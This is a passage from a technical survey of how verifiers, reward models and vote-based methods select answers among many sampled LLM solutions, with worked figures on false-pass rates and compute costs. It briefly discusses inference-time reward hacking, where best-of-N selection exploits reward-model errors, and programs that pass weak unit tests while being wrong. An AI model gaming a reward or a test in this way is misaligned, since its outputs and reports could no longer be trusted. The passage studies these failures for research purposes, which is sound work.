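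Selection accuracy can also level off, rather than fall, as samples are added. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, or 126 problems. They selected answers by majority vote, by the top score from an off-the-shelf reward model, and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%, a gain of about one problem. With all 10,000 samples, it answered only 53 problems correctly.

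Majority voting has to level off as more solutions are sampled, because a few correct ones don't change which answer is most common. The reward model's failure is more informative, because there was sound reasoning for it to detect. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to GSM8K problems that reached the correct answer, and over 90% had sound reasoning, even on problems the generator rarely solved. However, the reward model was a general one, and a verifier trained on solutions to these kinds of problems might have done better.

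The simplest remedy is to let several high-scoring solutions vote, so that one convincing mistake can't decide the answer. Cobbe and colleagues got their best results this way, and results from newer models are consistent with this. With Montgomery and colleagues' verifier, best-of-N soon stopped improving on AIME as they added solutions, and sometimes got worse. The weighted vote and the pessimistic rule kept improving, and stayed 2.2 to 5.6 points ahead of the plain vote from 2 solutions up to 128.

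Researchers have tried other ways of relying less on the top score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists regularization, rejection sampling and combining several reward models as methods that have had varying success. It studies soft best-of-N, which picks a solution at random but favours those with higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-N on robots with 75 candidate actions and found only a modest benefit. No single setting was best for both safety and task completion.

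Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize unusual solutions. Without an answer key, they train a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of the generator's typical solutions. The network predicts badly when a solution is unlike those it trained on, so its error measures how unusual the solution is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and returns the solution with the highest adjusted score.

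The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator and a general reward model. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each table entry gives the best accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Score used to choose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
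| Both | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. But the penalty alone also beat the reward model, and on two of the benchmarks adding the reward model's score made the results worse, so this reward model was weak to begin with. The MATH-500 figures are also strangely low, given that a vote among solutions from an even smaller Llama got 45% in Bay and Yearick's test.

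A more basic worry is that this method could favor the wrong majority answer it is meant to overrule. If most solutions make the same mistake, the correct minority may look unusual and receive the penalty. Yu and colleagues average their results over all problems, so the results don't show whether this happens.

### When right answers are rare

Overruling a confidently wrong majority means trusting an answer that fewer candidates reached, and a verifier's approval is weaker evidence that an answer is right when right answers are rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 candidates are right, and the verifier passes 90% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones. On average, it passes 45 right candidates and 47.5 wrong ones, so only about 48.6% of the candidates it passes are right.

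The table shows how this figure changes with the share of correct candidates and the verifier's error rate. In every case, the verifier passes 90% of correct candidates.

| Candidates that are right | Passes 20% of wrong ones | Passes 5% | Passes 1% | Passes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 66% | 89% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 19% | 49% | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 48% | 90% |

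A verifier that does very well when right and wrong candidates are equally common can therefore be nearly useless on a hard problem. The extra coverage that Brown and colleagues found came largely from problems where right answers were very rare. If 10 out of 10,000 solutions are right, most of the solutions a verifier passes will be right only if it passes fewer than 0.09% of the wrong ones. The reward model that found the lone solution to tan 100° + 4 sin 100° was this selective on that problem, but few verifiers will be this selective on most problems.

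Reducing false passes helps much more than reducing false rejections. In the 5% case, eliminating false rejections would raise the figure from 48.6% to only 51.3%, while halving false passes would raise it to 65.5%. The weak self-checkers described earlier, whose "sound" verdicts have likelihood ratios of at most 1.6, would raise a candidate's chance of being right from 5% to only about 8%.

Drawing more samples doesn't raise this ceiling. Let a be the chance that a candidate is right and passes, and let s be the chance that it passes at all. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that if the system picks at random among the passed candidates, and counts it as a failure when none pass, it succeeds with probability

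(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

In the example, a is 0.045 and s is 0.0925. Success is 30% with 10 candidates, 48% with 50 and 49% with 100, while coverage rises from 40% to 92% to 99%. With 100 candidates, a correct one is almost always available, but the system still fails to select it about half the time.

Taking a vote among the candidates the verifier passes can work better than picking one of them. Suppose that of the 1,000 candidates, 600 reach the same wrong answer, 350 are scattered across many other wrong answers, and 50 are right. If the verifier passes 45 of the right candidates and 5% of each wrong group, the right answer beats the popular wrong one by 45 votes to 30, even though it started 12 to 1 behind. But if the verifier passes 8% of the candidates with the popular wrong answer and none of the scattered ones, the popular wrong answer wins by 48 votes to 45. The average false-pass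 rate is about 5% in both cases, so whether the verifier can overrule a majority depends on how often it accepts the majority's particular mistake.

The same ceiling appears in programming, where unit tests verify a program by running it on chosen inputs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models keep writing programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then checked it with a more thorough set. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers.

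The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. The models solved easy tasks within a few tries, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computation was free. For some harsher penalties, the best choice was to make no attempts.

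Stroebl and colleagues argue that this ceiling applies to any verifier that sometimes passes wrong answers, although they tested only code. A verifier that ranks candidates can do better than its average false-pass rate implies if it is more reliable on the candidates it scores highest. Either way, as they conclude, extra samples can't make a weak model match a strong one whose first answer is right more often than the weak model's selected answers can ever be.

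Software checks can reduce false passes. *T1* (2025) uses tools to filter out wrong solutions, and proves for a simple case with two equally likely answers that best-of-N improves as the verifier gets better at rejecting the wrong one. The benefit depends on what the tool can check. A calculator would catch a solution that divides 91 by 3 and gets 31, but it would pass all 32 firefighter solutions in Korman's example because their arithmetic was correct.

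*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that most studies of best-of-N assume an accurate verifier, which practitioners rarely have. It analyzes how the generator's coverage and the verifier's errors together determine how far a selection method falls short of the best possible one. Improving only one of them may leave performance limited by the other.

### Shared blind spots

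A mistake becomes common among the generator's solutions because something about the problem makes the generator prone to it. If the verifier started as a copy of the generator, it may be prone to accepting the same mistake, and its false-pass rate will then be highest on the common wrong answers it is supposed to overrule.

One of Cobbe and colleagues' problems may illustrate this. Cindy carries a maths book and a science book that weigh 2 pounds each, a French book that weighs 4, an English book that weighs 3, and a history book that weighs twice as much as the English one. The total is 17 pounds. The 6B verifier selected a solution that left out the maths and science books and got 13. The 175B verifier selected one that counted only one of them and got 15. Both solutions add correctly but omit part of the problem, as with the missing 15 miles in Henry's bike trip. A model that tends to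 skip a clause when solving may also skip it when checking. But without the other 99 candidates, we can't tell whether either verifier had a correct solution to select.

A verifier that closely fits its generator also has advantages. That would explain why Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers did slightly better when they started from the generator, and why Meta's judge was most useful when trained on the generator's own solutions.

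Training on the generator's solutions may help correct blind spots. If the generator makes a mistake in 60 of its 100 solutions to a training problem, the verifier trains on that mistake 60 times, each time with the label 0, so the most common mistakes supply the most negative examples. The danger is greater on new problems, where the same kind of mistake appears in a form that the training set didn't cover. On balance, the evidence favours training on the generator's own samples, while the case against starting from the generator's weights is plausible but untested. A direct test would compare verifiers with different starting weights on only those problems where the majority answer is wrong.

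Different models miss many of the same errors, which limits the benefit of using a verifier from a different model. The eight judges in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* often accepted the same wrong MATH-500 answers. A single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine such calls raised these figures to 95.5% and 53.4%. This made a pass slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right, lowering the likelihood ratio from 1.84 to 1.79.

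On GPQA, using nine calls instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 candidates, the final answer was right 4.8 percentage points more often. The judges' mistakes seem to have been less consistent there, so a majority vote could correct some of them. Whether extra judges help therefore needs to be measured on the problems at hand.

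Generators also tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Mixing their solutions added 1.6 points, compared with the about 5 points expected if their failures had been independent.

An independent verifier can still help even if it is less accurate than the majority vote, as long as it makes different mistakes. Li and colleagues' small DeBERTa classifier is the better evidence for this, because its scores improved a vote that was far more accurate than the classifier. Agrawal and colleagues also saw gains when they switched to gpt-oss-120b as the checker, but it was much stronger than the generators, so the gains may have come from its ability rather than its independence.

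### Shortcuts and unfamiliar solutions

Training on final-answer labels rewards any feature that predicts success, including features unrelated to good reasoning. The easiest shortcut is to memorise the training answers, which dropout helps prevent. Cobbe and colleagues first gave GPT-3 extra pretraining with dropout, but Lightman and colleagues didn't use it, so it isn't essential. Cobbe and colleagues' tests don't show whether dropout would have delayed the decline beyond 400 samples.

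Some labels are wrong, either because flawed reasoning happened to reach the right answer or because the answer key has an error. Contractors who re-solved GSM8K problems still disagreed about 1.7% of them after a round of corrections. At the same rate, the training set would have about 130 such problems, affecting 13,000 of the verifier's 750,000 training solutions. Brown and colleagues found one wrong key among their 128 GSM8K problems. When the key is wrong, the generator's most common answer may be right and still get the label 0, which teaches the verifier to reject good reasoning.

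Another shortcut is to recognise easy problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that, on software tasks, a verifier gave higher average scores to tasks that the generator solved more often, with a correlation of 0.59. This makes a verifier look better than it is. Given one right and one wrong solution from anywhere in the test set, it scored the right one higher 79% of the time. When both solutions were to the same task, which is the only comparison that matters for choosing among candidates, the figure was 75%.

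Changing the generator can also make a verifier accept more wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used 19 reward models to compare wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with those from the 8B version. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19 reward models. That number fell to 9 when the threshold was reset for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. The larger model had been getting higher scores for all its answers, right or wrong, so the higher pass rate at the fixed threshold doesn't show that its mistakes were more convincing. Resetting the threshold fixes this without retraining, but only if someone notices that the old one no longer works.

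Unit tests have no threshold to adjust. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found false passes to be a bigger problem for weaker models, but they measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. That share can be higher for a weak model even if its wrong programs pass less often, because it writes more of them. If a weak model were right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, pass rates of 1.5% and 31% for their wrong programs would make about 12% of the weak model's passing programs wrong and 3% of the strong one's.

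A new subject can cause an outcome verifier more trouble than a new generator. Lightman and colleagues' ORM was less accurate than majority voting on small samples of calculus, chemistry and physics exam questions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports a larger failure for Weaver's combined score. Choosing the highest-scored solution answered 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems correctly but only about 43% of 646 GPQA questions, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. The Weaver paper had reported 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a smaller set, and its use of difficulty groups may explain part of the gap.

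Reasoning models produce another kind of unfamiliar text, the thousands of tokens of private reasoning they write before their solution. Montgomery and colleagues trained one version of their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on the final solutions alone and another on the private reasoning as well. They tested both on held-out problems with solutions from generators of four sizes. Including the reasoning lowered accuracy with best-of-N, the weighted vote and the pessimistic rule.

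They conclude that the extra text was mostly noise. This is plausible, since long reasoning often includes false starts, and a label for the final answer doesn't show which errors mattered. The second verifier was trained on such reasoning, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. A larger verifier might make better use of the extra text, but the practical advice for a small one is to leave it out.

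The natural way to fix an outdated verifier is to retrain it on new solutions from the current generator. The evidence from Meta's judges and V-STaR is positive but modest, and Uesato and colleagues saw no significant benefit from retraining. Resetting the threshold takes much less work, so it makes sense to try that first.

Training on convincing mistakes should help a verifier resist them, but the best evidence comes from process reward models. Lightman and colleagues used a small reward model to score 1,000 solutions to each problem, then built training sets from the most convincing wrong solutions (80%) and the most convincing of the remaining solutions (20%). Training on these sets, with steps labeled by their large reward model, was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as training on randomly chosen solutions. The largest set did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because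 selecting 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem left too little variety.

In "Let's Verify Step by Step", convincing wrong-answer solutions did not help the ORM, probably because an outcome label doesn't show where a solution goes wrong. The balance of right and wrong answers in the training set also matters. Only 13.2% of the solutions from the main phase of data collection reached the right answer, and the researchers expected problems from training an ORM on that set alone.

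Lightman and colleagues also tried to keep the examples hard by repeatedly retraining the small reward model that chose them. The process was unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting verifiers were no better than before.

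## Scoring whole solutions, scoring steps, and reasoning before the verdict

Training on convincing mistakes helped Lightman and colleagues' process reward model (PRM) but not their outcome reward model (ORM), so an ORM may not be the best verifier for overruling a wrong majority. The two main alternatives are a PRM, which is expensive to train because it learns from labels on individual steps, and a generative verifier, which takes a lot of compute to run because it writes out a check of the solution before giving its verdict.

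### How a process reward model reaches one score

Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral meant technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The PRM reads a finished solution once and predicts, after the last token of each step, how likely that step is to be right.

Choosing among solutions requires a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities, which estimates the chance that every step is right. The alternative is to use the lowest step probability. If four steps score 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, the product is 0.25 and the minimum is 0.30.

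Multiplying step scores penalises long solutions. Five steps scored at 0.97 give 0.86 and twenty give 0.54, while taking the minimum gives 0.97 for both. On MATH, the choice of rule hardly mattered, nor did counting neutral steps as good or bad. Accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 78.2%, a range of four problems out of 500.

Step labels make it easier to learn what went wrong. Suppose the first mistake in a ten-step solution is at step seven. An ORM is trained only on the fact that the solution failed, while a PRM is trained on labels that mark the first six steps as right and the seventh as wrong. Lightman and colleagues used no labels after the first error, so the PRM's labels add information only for wrong solutions.

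The PRM scored 78.2% on MATH, getting 43 more problems right than the majority vote, compared with 14 more for the ORM. It also did better than the ORM on unfamiliar subjects. The ORM scored below the vote on all three AP exams, but the PRM beat the vote by three questions in calculus, five in chemistry and two in physics. These margins are small, but all three favor the PRM. On the AMC, the ORM scored well above the vote, and the PRM scored about four points above the ORM.

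### The same solutions with three kinds of label

Those two verifiers differed in their training solutions as well as their labels. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large and consisted of randomly sampled solutions, while the PRM's consisted mostly of convincing wrong ones. Lightman and colleagues also trained small verifiers on identical solutions, which allows a fairer comparison. These small verifiers started from models with about 200 times less pretraining than GPT-4.

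Two series of verifiers learned from one label per solution, taken from the answer key in one series and from the large PRM in the other. A third series learned from the large PRM's step labels, up to the first wrong step. The large PRM counted a step as wrong if it gave the "negative" label a probability above 20%, and a solution as wrong if any step was wrong. Each verifier then chose among 500 solutions to every test problem.

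Step labels gave the best results at every size of training set. The comparison with the large PRM's whole-solution labels best isolates the effect of locating the error, because the same model supplied both sets of labels. Lightman and colleagues consider this the fairer test of outcome labels, since solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning do not distort it. For someone who has only an answer key, the relevant gap is the larger one, between step labels and labels based on the final answer. Closing either gap this way still depends on human labelling, because the large PRM was trained on hundreds of thousands of human labels.

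This result seems to conflict with Uesato and colleagues' work on GSM8K, where an ORM and a PRM did almost equally well. Lightman and colleagues attribute the near tie to the amount of data. In their experiment, training on a small number of solutions with step labels worked about as well as training on a large number with outcome labels, and Uesato and colleagues had far fewer step labels. This explanation fits both sets of results, but Lightman and colleagues inferred it from MATH and didn't repeat the GSM8K experiment with more labels.

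### Fourteen subjects instead of one

Lightman and colleagues based their case for PRMs on mathematics and careful human labels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested whether it holds in other domains. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. Paying people to label each step would have been very expensive, so they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label the steps.

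They trained four verifiers from the same starting models: an ORM and a PRM that output a score directly (discriminative), and an ORM and a PRM that write out their reasoning first (generative). In mathematics, with human step labels, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as usual. With 1.5 billion parameters, the discriminative ORM chose worse answers than majority voting did. Both generative verifiers beat both discriminative ones.

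The ranking changed in the tests across the 14 subjects. The discriminative ORM matched the discriminative PRM, the generative PRM fell behind, and the generative ORM did best overall, with no notable weakness in any subject. The pattern held for solutions from four other generators.

Lee and colleagues give two main reasons, one of which is the length of the solutions. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, a correct ten-step solution passes every check 82% of the time, but a correct forty-step solution does so only 45% of the time. Long solutions also more often contain a mistake that the generator later corrects, and a PRM trained only on steps up to the first error has no examples of such corrections.

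To test this, they looked at solutions in ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical reasoning, that had at least one wrong step but a correct final answer. These made up 15.3% of the cases. The PRMs did especially badly on them, and the larger PRMs did worse than the smaller ones. But this group can include both lucky solutions and genuine recoveries, and the test counted rejecting either kind as an error. That scoring is reasonable if only the final answer matters, but it penalizes PRMs unfairly if someone will rely on the working.

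They also prove that a PRM's error grows with the number of steps while an ORM's stays bounded. The ORM's bound assumes that the variance of its error doesn't depend on length, so the theorem partly assumes the contrast it is meant to explain. In the data, the generative PRM's gain over the vote was clearly smaller in subjects with longer solutions (correlation −0.61), but the discriminative PRM's gain was practically uncorrelated with solution length (−0.06).

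The other reason, noisy labels, explains the discriminative PRM better. Its performance dropped sharply when Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels. The generative PRM was robust to this noise but was hurt by the way they filtered its training data. They kept a written check only if its verdicts on the steps matched the labels, which checks of long solutions seldom did. This left 94,156 training examples, mostly of shorter solutions, compared with 171,780 for the generative ORM. So part of the generative PRM's failure comes from this filter, not from checking steps itself.

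Another experiment supports the idea that ORMs' scores depend on the working. Lee and colleagues replaced every step before the last with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' performance fell substantially, and the larger ORMs lost more. The change should have made little difference if the ORMs had only memorised which answers were right.

### Step scores without step labels

If labels for steps are expensive or unreliable, a verifier could learn to score steps from final answers alone. The usual method is to restart the generator many times from each step and label the step by how often the generator reaches the right answer. Like an ORM's score partway through a solution, this label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. A good step can therefore get a low label because the generator tends to make mistakes later.

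Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid the restarts. Their model predicts, after each step t, the probability pₜ that the solution already contains an error. It then combines these into one prediction for the whole solution,

Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ is proportional to exp(pₜ / α),

and training pushes this number towards 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Steps that look worse get more weight. If four steps have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, the plain average is 0.45 and the maximum is 0.8. With α = 1 the formula gives 0.57, and with α = 0.2 it gives 0.78.

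Using the maximum is the most direct way to model the idea that one bad step ruins a solution. When Jia and colleagues tried it, the model gave meaningful predictions only after the final step, which made it an ordinary ORM. The weighted sum prevents this because every step still affects the result.

On ProcessBench, their 7-billion-parameter verifier found the first error more accurately than the other methods they trained without human step labels, with an average F1 score of 40.2 against 38.1 for the next best. F1 here balances accuracy on correct and faulty solutions. When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the verifier also beat majority voting with all three generators.

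| Generator | Majority vote | Jia and colleagues' verifier | Net gain in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% | 35.4% | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 67.8% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 71.4% | 4 |

The gain is large where the vote is usually wrong and almost vanishes with the best generator. The comparison included five other methods for training PRMs but no plain ORM, so it doesn't show that scoring steps helped choose answers.

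Jia and colleagues say their verifier still trails PRMs trained on human step labels. Lucky solutions may be part of the reason, since they match the answer key and are therefore labeled free of errors. In a separate test, the researchers removed this problem by reducing human step labels to one label per solution. With these labels and the best setting of α, their method nearly matched a PRM trained on all the step labels.

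### Plausible steps that are wrong

Human step labels can also be skewed towards correct steps. In Lightman and colleagues' data, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions reach the right answer. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that training on such unbalanced data makes PRMs overrate steps that merely look plausible. The table uses their figures for how often five verifiers judge steps correctly, and its last column divides the first rate by the second.

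| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 1.4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 1.2 |
| ThinkPRM-7B (generative) | 83.3% | 49.1% | 1.7 |
| GenPRM-7B (generative) | 52.3% | 26.1% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 82.9% | 41.8% | 2.0 |

These ratios are no better than those of the small generators that checked their own work in Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues' experiment. But the ratios are for single steps, and a PRM may have several chances to detect an error in a faulty solution.

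The proposed remedy trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same beginning, so that it scores the right one above the wrong one. Human labels supplied about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues made more by treating a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step, because it comes too early. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs with no new labelling. The share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%. However, a later step may be true, so the PRM could learn to penalise sound solutions that skip a line of working.

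### Training a verifier to write out its check

A discriminative verifier has to judge a solution in a single pass. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier that reasons before giving its verdict. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write step-by-step checks of solutions to GSM8K training problems. They also gave Gemini a correct reference solution, because the checks it wrote without one were often poor. Guessing gives the right yes-or-no verdict half the time, so a correct verdict is only weak evidence that the check is good.

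They discarded every check whose verdict disagreed with the answer key. Then they trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to write the remaining checks when given only the problem and the candidate solution. The training used ordinary text prediction and also included examples of solving problems. The model is still an ORM because its labels come from final answers, but it reasons before giving a verdict.

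At test time, the verifier writes a check and ends by answering "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The probability it gives to "Yes" is the score for that check. Any one check may contain a mistake, so the system writes 32 and averages their scores.

In one GSM8K problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to streaming services. Netflix costs $10, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. A candidate solution overlooks the word "each", much as PaLM overlooked the 15 miles, so it computes $8 for the pair instead of $16 and a saving of $42 instead of $34. A discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999, and the generative one scored it 0.0015.

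The difference was smaller on a MATH problem, which was harder than anything in either verifier's training data. The candidate solution simplified the equation of a line incorrectly. The discriminative verifier gave it 0.827 and the generative one gave it 0.438, which is correctly below 0.5, but only slightly.

Using the generative verifier to choose among Gemini's solutions raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. That beat GPT-4 in 2024, but gpt-4.1-mini now does better with a vote among five samples. The MATH-500 result is now stronger evidence. A verifier trained only on grade-school problems raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%, so its ability to check solutions carried over to harder problems.

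### General-purpose verifiers

A strong enough model may not need training to act as a verifier. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises trained reward models for generalising poorly beyond their training data, and ordinary prompted judges for scoring too coarsely. On a set of programming tasks, a judge that gave whole-number scores produced ties in 27% of its comparisons.

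Their system shows a model two candidates and prompts it to rate each on a 20-point scale. It then averages all the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. Suppose the model gives one candidate a 90% chance of an 18 and a 10% chance of a 10, and gives the other a 60% chance of an 18 and a 40% chance of a 10. The most likely rating is 18 for both, but the averages are 17.2 and 14.8, which breaks the tie. The system also repeats each comparison and averages over several criteria.

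Comparing every pair of 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues first arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare neighbours, then compare every candidate with the few that did best. If those few are the top three, this takes 74 comparisons.

The finer scale raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%, and using 16 repetitions instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. These gains are modest for the extra work, and more than a fifth of the pairs were still ranked incorrectly. The system's best results are in programming, robotics and medicine, including 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. In mathematics, Kwok and colleagues used it only as a training reward, which made learning about 1.1 times as efficient. The system is therefore promising for tasks where candidates have no short final answer to count, but these results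 offer little evidence about overruling a vote in mathematics.

### Checking solutions or drawing more of them

Comparisons between generative verifiers and voting usually give both the same number of candidates, which ignores the cost of the checks. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, gave both the same amount of computation. If a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost as much as

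S(1 + λV)

solutions without checks. Their trained verifier's checks were about twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. A budget of 130 solutions could then pay for a vote among 130, or for 26 candidates with two checks each, or for only two candidates with 32 checks each.

Singhi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B as both generator and verifier on 128 MATH problems. The verifier matched the majority vote with a quarter as many candidates. But when they included the computation used for checking, the verifier needed eight times as much computation to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. They found the same general pattern with other models, including reasoning models, and on other tasks.

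The checks are still useful. The vote stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and the verifier helped most on hard problems, where a wrong answer is most likely to get the most votes. Its relative improvement over the vote there was up to 30%. For large compute budgets, Singhi and colleagues advise increasing the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution, on a logarithmic scale. At the lower ratio, ten times the compute would allow about four times as many solutions, with 2.5 times as many checks on each.

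Their verifier picked the top-scored solution without counting votes, which probably put it at a disadvantage. Montgomery and colleagues removed that disadvantage by applying the pessimistic rule, which combines scores with votes, to both kinds of verifier. They compared their 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier with Heimdall, a generative verifier built from the same 32-billion-parameter model as the generator. The table shows the average time per AIME 2025 problem on one high-end graphics processor.

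| Candidates | Writing them | Scoring them directly | Two written checks of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 277 s | 0.1 s | 559 s |
| 8 | 448 s | 0.4 s | 993 s |
| 32 | 1,434 s | 1.7 s | 3,424 s |
| 128 | 5,514 s | 6.7 s | 13,161 s |

In 24 minutes, the system can generate 32 candidates and score them with the small verifier, or generate 8 and have Heimdall check each one twice. The small verifier still has to be combined with majority voting, because on its own it performs worse than voting when there are many candidates.

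The small verifier with votes beat Heimdall with votes at every budget below about 22 minutes. The headline advantage of 15.3 points is at 13.8 minutes, when, by these timings, Heimdall had time for only one or two candidates and so had almost nothing to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, enough time for four candidates, the gap was down to 2.8 points. Heimdall moved ahead at larger budgets because extra candidates were no longer adding much. The crossover point will depend on the models and the problems.

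### Reading all the candidates together

The verifiers above that score one solution at a time account for agreement only through a separate formula. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate the probability that each candidate is correct, using the generator's internal representation of every candidate's final answer and the share of candidates that agree with it. The network can compare all the answers or only the matching ones, and it learns how to weight each comparison from final-answer labels.

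With 64 candidate solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, this verifier got 58.7% on AMC 12 problems, while the best alternative, a 7-billion-parameter PRM, got 55.2%. The same network trained on one candidate at a time did no better than a much simpler network, so the improvement came from reading the candidates together. The improvement was consistent only with 16 or more candidates.

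In one of their examples, only one of 16 solutions to a competition problem was right. A simple scorer ranked it first, but the weighted vote, which uses a fixed formula, ranked it lower because no other solution agreed with it. Weighted voting also made the PRM less accurate on all five benchmarks, the opposite of what Montgomery and colleagues found with their verifier. This is probably because the plain vote was the worst method on every benchmark here, so adding votes to the scores mostly added errors.

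The learned combination also depends less on matching answers correctly. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, Kim and colleagues used a coin flip instead of a program to decide whether two answers were the same. The score of a weighted vote fell from 32.1% to 24.6%, while that of their verifier, retrained with the coin flips, fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%.

The network judged 16 candidates in 0.006 seconds. GenSelect, which prompts a language model to read all the candidates and pick the best, took about 130 seconds. The network can therefore score answers while the generator is still working, and the system can stop once a score is high enough. On MATH, stopping early matched the best accuracy of the one-at-a-time verifiers with less than half the tokens. But the network needs access to the generator's internal states, so it can't be used with models available only through an API.

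### Which verifier for which case

A small discriminative ORM combined with the vote is the sensible default for mathematics problems when a program can match the answers and the budget allows up to a few dozen candidates. The ORM uses almost no compute, so the rest of the budget can go to generating candidates. If the generator's internal states are available and there are at least 16 candidates, a verifier that processes the candidates' states together is worth trying instead.

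A PRM makes sense when accurate step labels already exist and solutions are short, as Lee and colleagues also advise. It is also the better choice when people will use the working as well as the answer, because it has learned to reject solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. When step labels are noisy, or solutions are long and include self-corrections, Lee and colleagues recommend an ORM, preferably a generative one.

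A generative verifier is also the better choice when training data is scarce. When Lee and colleagues trained verifiers on one subject at a time, the discriminative ones became much less accurate, while the generative ones lost little accuracy. The extra computation matters less when majority voting has stopped improving and a wrong answer would have serious consequences. One way to limit it is to send only disputed problems to the generative verifier, as Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues did with their prompted checker.
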